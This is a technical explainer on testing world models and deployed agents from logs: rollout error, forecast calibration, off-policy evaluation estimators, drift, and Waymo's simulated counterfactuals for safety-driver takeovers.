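Investigators need to test a simulator or world model on recordings that its developers didn't use to build or train it. They start it from a recorded moment, supply the actions the robot took next, and compare its predictions with what happened. A video world model can start directly from the recorded images, but a physics simulator needs estimates of the objects' positions, weights and friction, and of anything the cameras couldn't see.

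Checking only the next step isn't enough. Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Persistent Robot World Models* that developers usually train world models to continue real images, but during a long run a model has to continue images that it generated itself. Small errors become part of the input and lead to larger ones. In one of their examples, a bowl turned into a shapeless blob within seconds. If a world model gets the important facts right in 98% of one-second clips, and its mistakes are independent, it will get through 40 seconds without a mistake only 45% of the time.

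The investigator should therefore let the model run on its own output and measure the error at several points, as Ma and colleagues did over 40 seconds. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which is higher when the generated pixels match the real ones more closely.

| World model | 0–8 s | 8–16 s | 16–24 s | 24–32 s | 32–40 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 14.05 | 8.71 | 7.24 | 6.82 | 6.88 |
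| Cosmos 2.5 | 13.65 | 13.75 | 13.40 | 13.13 | 12.83 |
| Wan 2.1 | 14.46 | 13.63 | 13.63 | 13.49 | 13.37 |
| Wan 2.1 with added memory | 19.82 | 17.01 | 17.52 | 17.51 | 17.41 |

An eight-second test would rank SVD slightly above Cosmos 2.5, although SVD becomes far worse than Cosmos soon afterward. The test should last as long as the horizon in the claim.

Comparing the position of the object, whether the gripper is holding it, and whether the task succeeds is more useful than matching pixels, because most of the image may be background. A video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background, and Ma and colleagues found that world models with more stable backgrounds tended to do worse at reproducing real outcomes (a correlation of −0.45).

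Each recording shows only one possible continuation, so a mismatch in a single run is weak evidence against the stand-in. The investigator can instead run the stand-in several times from each recorded moment, with the policy choosing its own actions, and treat the share of successes as a forecast. The next step is to check how well these forecasts are calibrated against the real outcomes. The sample should include many failures and come from the policy the claim is about, in situations like those in the claim.

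This check still requires real trials. When the success rate is near 50%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 independent trials, or 26 hours at the manual pace Sandhu and colleagues report. Two sets of real trials will also differ by chance. With 24 trials in each set, the margin of error on the difference is about 28 points, so a stand-in whose success rate is off by 15 points could easily pass.

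The result applies only to the version tested. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) changed how a world model compresses images and raised its correlation with real policy results by as much as 0.45. The opposite change could lower the correlation by a similar amount, so each new version needs its own check.

Counterfactual replays are the hardest to check because there is no recording of what would have happened. Li and colleagues altered the robot's recorded movements in 160 cases and asked people to look for physically implausible interactions in the generated videos. The reviewers found such interactions in 48% of videos before the model's special training and 6% afterwards. A plausible video can still show the wrong outcome, but the investigator can test some of these predictions by making the same change in new real trials.

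For an attribution claim, the investigator should feed the robot's network the images the robot received, not generated ones. If generated images wrongly show a cup rising with the gripper, the network may well represent a successful grasp, but that doesn't show what it represented when the real cup stayed on the table.

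## Deployed agents in a world that cannot be reset

A person can put a dropped cup back in a robot's gripper, but nobody can undo what has happened at a busy junction, in a company's live database or to a customer who has read a wrong answer. In these settings, an investigator sees only one continuation from each moment. Some checks still work because they need only a good record of what the agent observed, did and predicted, but other questions can't be answered from the record, however long it grows.

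### Checks that need no reset

Suppose an online shop uses a support agent that either answers a customer's request itself or passes it to a person. Before starting, the agent states the probability that the customer's problem will be solved within a day. An investigator can later group the requests by forecast and compare each forecast with the share of problems that were solved within a day. For 1,000 requests with a forecast of 70%, the margin of error on that share is about 3 percentage points.

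The system has to store each forecast, with the exact event and deadline, before anyone knows the outcome. It also needs an outcome for every forecast. If customers with unsolved problems give up without telling the shop, the agent will look more successful than it is.

The investigator can also re-run the agent on its logged inputs, since the agent's network is often easy to store even when its surroundings can't be reproduced. Given the same network, memory and inputs, the investigator can recover the agent's value estimates, its activations and the probability of each action. In deployment, attribution claims are therefore easier to check than accuracy claims. To find out whether a car's software predicted that a pedestrian would wait, the investigator needs the software and the sensor data up to that moment, but doesn't need to recreate the encounter.

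A re-run can follow the log only until the agent departs from the logged actions. After that, the log shows how the world responded to a different action. An agent with a 95% chance of repeating its logged action at each step has only a 36% chance of repeating all of the first 20. The investigator can force the logged actions and keep reading the agent's estimates, but this gives estimates only for situations that occurred.

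To learn about other actions, the shop can randomise some low-stakes choices. For example, a coin flip could decide whether the agent answers a simple delivery question or passes it on. Because the flip doesn't depend on the customer, a difference in outcomes beyond chance must come from the choice. With 400 requests in each group and success rates near 70%, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points.

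### Estimating the results of other actions

Off-policy evaluation uses the log of one policy to estimate how another would do. Suppose the support agent chose between answering and passing on with equal probability, and we want to evaluate a target policy that answers 90% of the time. The importance-sampling estimator gives more weight to actions that the target policy takes more often than the logging policy did:

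$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

For request $i$, $x_i$ is what the agent saw, $a_i$ is its action and $r_i$ is the reward. The target policy is $\pi$, and the logging policy is $\mu$. Here each request that the agent answered has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each one that it passed on has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Suppose the log contains 500 requests of each kind, with 400 successes among those answered and 300 among those passed on. The estimate is (1.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 300)/1,000, or 78%. This is correct, because 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%.

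The doubly robust estimator, which Jeunen (2025), in *Meta Off-Policy Estimation*, sets out alongside importance sampling, adds a model $\hat r$ that predicts the reward of each action:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the model's prediction for the target policy, and the second uses the logged results to correct it. If the model wrongly predicts 70% success for both actions, the first term is 70%. Answered requests succeed 10 points more often than predicted, which adds 0.5 × 1.8 × 10 = 9 points, while the others succeed 10 points less often, which subtracts 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1 point. The total is again 78%. The estimator is right on average if either the action probabilities or the reward model is right.

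Importance sampling can fail much more often when the true action probabilities are missing and have to be estimated. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) tested estimators on decisions about whom to treat with a limited budget, such as which 20% of customers should receive an offer. When Li replaced the true logging probabilities with estimates, the share of test settings in which importance sampling failed rose from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%. The doubly robust estimator's results hardly changed. An agent that samples its actions already computes their probabilities, so storing them takes little extra work.

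The logging policy must also sometimes take every action the target policy would take, a condition called overlap. If the support agent never passed on a refund request, the log contains no information about what happens when it does. When overlap is weak, a few records with large weights dominate the result. A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. In Li's experiments, its median fell from 56% to 19% of the number of records as the logged choices moved away from the target's. The failure rate of importance sampling rose from 8% to 32% in the settings with the least random logging.

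Li found that the warning sign ranked different logging set-ups well by risk, with an AUROC of 0.85, but was weak at ranking policies within one log. With a poor estimate of the logging probabilities, the AUROC fell to 0.05, so the riskiest estimates looked the safest. Li created the logs artificially and kept every weight at or below 50, but real logs can contain much larger weights.

Finally, nothing outside the log may influence both the action and the outcome. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) gives the example of doctors who choose treatments using facts that aren't in the data. The support agent meets this condition if it samples its actions from recorded probabilities based only on recorded inputs, but human involvement can break it. Suppose half of the requests are easy and half are hard, and the agent would solve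 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. A supervisor who has spoken to the customers lets it answer 80% of the easy requests but only 20% of the hard ones, and doesn't record why. In the log, the agent will then have solved 82% of the requests it answered, and collecting more records won't bring that figure closer to 70%.

Using the same log to choose a policy and to evaluate it also requires special care. If an investigator picks the policy that looks best on the log, its estimated value will be too high on average. In Li's tests, fitting policies on some parts of the data and evaluating them on others reduced this bias by 58–92%. The resulting estimate applies to the procedure for choosing policies rather than to the one policy fitted to all the data.

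For single decisions, off-policy evaluation can work well on real data. The Open Bandit Dataset contains recommendations that an online shop made under two policies, one of which chose at random. Jeunen used the random policy's records to estimate the other policy's value and compared the estimate with what that policy had achieved. Combining several estimators gave a confidence interval less than half as wide as the best single estimator's, and the narrower interval was still consistent with the measured value.

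### Why long episodes need so much data

When an episode contains many decisions, its importance weight is the product of the weights of all of them. Suppose each episode has 20 decisions between two actions. The target policy takes them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the logging policy took each half the time. Each decision has a weight of 1.8 or 0.2, with equal probability, so the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is

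$$0.5 \times 1.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 1.64$$

Over 20 independent decisions, the average squared weight is $1.64^{20}$, or about 20,000. Dividing the number of logged episodes by this figure gives the effective number of direct rollouts. It takes about 20,000 logged episodes to equal a single direct rollout of the target policy. The exact number depends on how the returns vary with the actions, but the growth is exponential:

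| Decisions per episode | Logged episodes needed to equal one direct rollout |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 141 |
| 20 | about 20,000 |
| 40 | about 390 million |

This happens because the log contains hardly any episodes like those of the target policy. The target policy takes its preferred action at least 18 times in 68% of its episodes, but the logging policy does so in about one episode in 5,000. A log of 1,000 episodes has an 82% chance of containing no such episodes. In that case, if every episode has the same return, the estimate averages about a third of the true value. The estimator is still unbiased because the logs that do contain such an episode produce estimates that are far too high.

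Small differences between policies compound. A language-model agent makes a choice at every token. If two versions of it differ so little that the average squared weight per token is 1.01, the average squared weight for a run of 1,000 tokens is about 21,000.

The doubly robust estimator can reduce the noise, but Taufiq points out that it still relies on importance sampling ratios and has high variance when the policies differ a lot. According to *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026), importance sampling over long horizons often gives overly conservative bounds. A very wide interval is still useful because it shows that the data can't support a confident claim, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reading intervals this way.

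Another approach is to weight states instead of whole sequences of actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tests this approach and others on a simulated programme of home visits to families, with up to 64 decisions per family. The state is one of five levels of need, so an estimator can track how often each policy reaches each level at each step. This takes 320 numbers, whereas there are more than $10^{19}$ possible sequences of visits. But *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) explains that this works only if the record includes every part of the state that carries the effects of earlier actions forward. For a coding agent, the state may include millions of files in a combination that never occurs again.

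Small changes to the current policy are much easier to evaluate, and *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* describes evaluating them as a recent line of research. If the target policy took the two actions with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the average squared weight per decision would be 1.04. Over 20 decisions, about two logged episodes would then provide as much information as one direct rollout.

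### Checking a critic one step at a time

Bellman calibration, which van der Laan and Kallus (2025) introduced in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoids the long product of weights by checking one step at a time. A value estimate $v$ is Bellman calibrated if

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R + \gamma v(S') \mid v(S)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the current state, $R$ is the next reward and $S'$ is the next state. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a critic assigns 1,000 logged situations a value of 0.70. For each situation, the investigator adds $R$ to 0.9 times the critic's estimate for $S'$, then averages the results. If the average is 0.64, the critic's estimates at the 0.70 level are inconsistent by 0.06. When the log comes from another policy, the investigator needs a weight for only one action, and a one-step version of the doubly robust estimator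 can reduce the effect of errors in that weight.

A correct value function always passes this test, but a wrong one can pass too. For example, two situations may be equally common, with the next step always ending in success (worth 1) in one and failure (worth 0) in the other. A critic that assigns 0.5 to both is right on average but wrong by 0.5 in each.

Errors can also look very small over a single step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a critic that is 0.5 too high everywhere is inconsistent by only 0.005, because its next estimate is too high as well. Van der Laan and Kallus's bound on the value error therefore multiplies the calibration error by at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 here, and by more if the log covers the target policy's future states poorly. This means long horizons are still a problem, even though the test uses single steps. The bound also includes an error from giving the same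 value to states that differ, which calibration can't remove.

In one experiment, van der Laan and Kallus adjusted a critic for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to make the critic's estimates more consistent. The calibration error fell by a little over a fifth, but the error in the estimated value of the policies fell by only 2%, so the better calibration score was weak evidence of better value estimates.

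*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (Morimura, 2026) presents a successor that combines a large log with a small sample collected by running the target policy. Suppose the support agent's critic gives 0.5 to both refund requests and technical problems, but the true values are 0.7 and 0.3. Ordinary Bellman calibration puts both in one group, so it can't correct them separately. Morimura uses the small sample to train a model of the critic's errors and groups situations by predicted error instead, which can raise the value for refund requests and lower it for technical problems.

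The table shows the typical error against a reference value estimated by running the target policy. The scales differ between rows.

| Test | Original critic | Bellman calibration | Error-guided version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers, neural critic | 0.833 | 0.718 | 0.608 |
| Small synthetic problem | 0.429 | 0.451 | 0.364 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 25.66 | 29.48 | 22.98 |
| Hopper (simulated robot) | 4.95 | 5.02 | 4.58 |
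| Walker2d (simulated robot) | 7.20 | 7.44 | 6.69 |

Ordinary Bellman calibration increased the average error in four of these five tests. The new version reduced it in all five, but between 73% and 93% of the original error remained. On two of the robot tasks, adding the predicted error to the critic's estimate worked about equally well. The method needs overlap between the policies, and some of Morimura's guarantees assume that the error depends on only a few features of the state.

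For an attribution claim about the critic, the number to use is still its original estimate, not the corrected one.

### One outcome from each state

Imagine two shops. In the first, every request has a 50% chance of success. In the second, half of the requests are certain to succeed and half are certain to fail, and nothing in the records shows which are which. Each request occurs only once. In both shops, about half of the requests succeed in no predictable pattern, so the logs look the same no matter how many requests are collected.

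A critic that values every request at 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25 in both shops, but it is exactly right in the first and wrong by 0.5 on every request in the second. The noise correction used for rollouts can't distinguish the two cases because it needs at least two returns from the same state.

With resets, we could tell the shops apart after a handful of requests. If we restarted each request ten times, all ten runs would agree every time in the second shop, but for only one in 512 requests in the first.

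Without resets, our best hope of learning whether requests had different chances of success is a recorded feature that separates the successes from the failures. If requests with an order number nearly always succeed and the others nearly always fail, we can reject the idea that all requests had the same chance. An agent's own forecasts can also serve as such a feature. If they reliably predict which requests will succeed, the chances must have differed, at least given the information behind the forecasts. But if no recorded feature separates successes from failures, the chances may have been equal, or the records may lack the feature that made the difference.

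We can conclude less about a single forecast when the world cannot be reset. If an agent gives a request a 70% chance of succeeding and the request fails, the forecast may still have been excellent. If 70% of all such requests succeed, the forecasts are calibrated as a group, but this request may have had a 5% chance because of something nobody recorded. Whether the agent should have known about it depends on what its history contained.

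### Rare disasters, drift and people who react

A disaster that hasn't happened may still be possible but rare, since $n$ independent episodes without one are compatible with a risk of up to about $3/n$ per episode. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. An event that never occurred over that distance could still happen about once every 90 million miles. This bound applies only to the average mix of roads and software versions in those miles, and a new version has no miles of its own. Off-policy evaluation can't provide the missing evidence about a disaster that would follow only from actions the logged policy never took.

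The world can also change while the data accumulate. Suppose an agent forecasts a 70% chance of success for every task over a year, but 90% of its tasks succeed before a change in the company's software and 50% succeed afterwards. If half the tasks came before the change, the forecasts look perfectly calibrated over the year. Checking shorter periods can reveal the problem, but with only 50 forecasts in a period, the margin of error on the success rate is about 13 percentage points. A gradual change may therefore go unnoticed until it is large.

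Some agents change too, because their developers update them or because they learn during use. In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) evaluate policies on old experimental data and then run them in a simulator. They warn that the offline estimate describes a fixed rule, while the running policy keeps learning from its own results. Their simulator uses exactly the same reward probabilities as the process that generated the data, so they treat it as a best case without drift.

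People also react to agents. Customers may learn which phrases make the support agent grant a refund, and other drivers may become bolder around a cautious car. Earlier logs then show only how people behaved before they adapted. Forecasts can change outcomes too. Suppose supervisors take over every request that the agent gives itself a 20% chance of solving, and they solve 80% of them. The agent will look far too pessimistic even if it would have solved exactly 20% on its own.

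A related problem is that one person's treatment can affect another person's outcome. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, assume that the result in one situation depends only on the action taken there, and point out that this may not hold in social networks. If the agent promises one customer the last item in stock, it can't keep the same promise to the next. Treating the two requests as separate trials would misjudge a policy that promises everyone an item.

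Irreversible actions pose a different problem. After an agent deletes a company's only copy of a database, nobody can go back and observe what would have happened if it had asked for permission. The company also cannot randomize whether an agent deletes databases. A sensible policy almost never takes such an action, so its data lack the overlap needed to evaluate a policy that does. Safe deployments therefore often provide the least data about the choices people most want to know about.

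### When a human steps in

Human supervision makes deployment safer but removes some of the outcomes needed to judge the agent. Suppose supervisors take over 20% of the support agent's requests, and the agent solves 95% of the rest. Without the takeovers, its overall success rate could have been anywhere from 76%, if it had failed all the requests they took over, to 96%, if it had solved them all. Leaving these requests out would probably make the agent look too good, because supervisors tend to step in when things are going badly.

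Waymo faced this problem while testing its cars with trained operators behind the wheel. An operator who takes over may have prevented a collision, or the car might have managed perfectly well. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the company used simulation to judge what would have happened:

1. Start a simulation with the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, and run the driving software on the recorded sensor data.
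2. Check whether the car's simulated path overlaps with the recorded path of anyone else.
3. If it does, replace the other person's recorded path with the output of a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
4. Check again for contact and estimate how severe it would be.

The third step is necessary because other people had reacted to what the operator did. In one example, the car starts to slow down for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian doesn't want to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation the car continues to slow down, and the recorded car behind would drive into it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

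The results cover 6.1 million miles with operators and 65,000 miles without them. Schwall and colleagues count 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. In the eight most severe, an airbag deployed or would have been expected to, and five of those eight were simulated. Counting only the actual contacts would have left out most of the total. But more than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact, so counting every takeover as a prevented collision would have been even more misleading.

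Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". One limitation is that their models of other people give a single response to each situation, although reaction times vary. Suppose 30% of drivers would react too slowly to avoid a collision. A model with a typical reaction time would predict no collisions in ten such cases, when about three would have occurred. Running each case with many reaction times would instead give a probability of collision, which Schwall and colleagues mention as a more complex option.

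The simulations also used the same software version that had been driving. Waymo had used the takeovers from 2019 to improve its later software, so testing the later version on those same events could have made it look better than it was. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) adds that the simulated car has to brake like the real one, and concludes that neither simulation nor real driving is enough by itself.

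Waymo now has far more miles without a human driver than it did in 2020, and these miles avoid the problem of operator takeovers. Waymo describes the crash data from them as retrospective validation. An investigator could compare the crash rate with the one the earlier simulations implied, after allowing for changes in roads and software. Even close agreement would support the simulations only on average, because nobody can observe what would have happened without a particular takeover.

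Companies are harder to compare. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that US rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, or whether a human was driving during those miles. A reader of these reports therefore can't distinguish a company that had ten crashes in one million miles from one that had ten in 100 million.

Learned world models may eventually replace hand-built simulations of takeovers, but they can be badly wrong about collisions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested three of them on scenes from real accidents, half a second before the collision. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, predicted a collision in 9% and 12% of their simulated futures. A new model trained on accident videos predicted one in 86%, but it also predicted collisions in 8% of futures for similar scenes without an accident.

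The new model's 8% false collision rate matters because so few takeovers prevent a collision. If one takeover in 1,000 did and the same rates applied, the model would predict about 81 collisions per 1,000 takeovers, about 80 of them false. Vista, with a false collision rate of 2%, would predict about 20 and usually miss the real one. These totals depend heavily on the type of scene, since the false collision rate was at most 1% on another set of routine scenes.

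### What to log in advance

Much of the missing evidence is cheap to record at the time and impossible to recover later. A useful log for a deployed agent contains at least the following:

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every forecast, with its event, deadline and time, before the outcome | Testing calibration |
| The agent's exact inputs and memory, its model version and its sampler settings | Re-running the agent to recover its estimates |
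| The probability of each available action, including those not taken | Off-policy evaluation |
| Facts about the situation that the agent couldn't see | Separating situations with different chances of success |
| All outcomes, including late and missing ones, and the total number of episodes or miles | Calculating rates without counting only the reported cases |
| Every takeover, with its time and reason, and what the agent was about to do | Estimating what the agent would have done alone |
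| Who saw each forecast, and what they did about it | Detecting forecasts that changed their own outcomes |
| Changes to the agent, its tools and its surroundings | Checking for drift |

If the agent runs on a hosted model, the developer should store the agent's value estimates or activations where possible, because the provider may withdraw the model. Occasional snapshots of the parts of the environment that can be copied, such as a sandbox, keep some of the reset-based methods available.

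Developers can also choose a logging policy that makes later evaluation easier. Douglas and colleagues show that if developers know nothing about the rewards or the policies to be evaluated, choosing uniformly at random gives the best protection against the worst case. With some knowledge, a more focused policy can do far better. In their simulation, the target policy chose among the ten best of 10,000 recommendations. A log of 1,000 records that focused on ten recommendations with high estimated rewards was as informative as 100,000 records of uniformly random choices. Random logging picks one of the target's ten recommendations only about once in 1,000 records. But a focused log can't show the value of a recommendation the agent never tried, so the agent should keep a small, recorded probability of taking every acceptable action.

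Takeovers can be partly random too, where mistakes do little harm. The shop could let the agent finish a random 10% of the simple requests that a supervisor wanted to take over, and apologise to the customer if the agent fails. Twenty such requests would give a first estimate of how often those takeovers are necessary, with a margin of error of about 22 points. Nobody should run this experiment on a public road, so the estimate there has to come from simulation.
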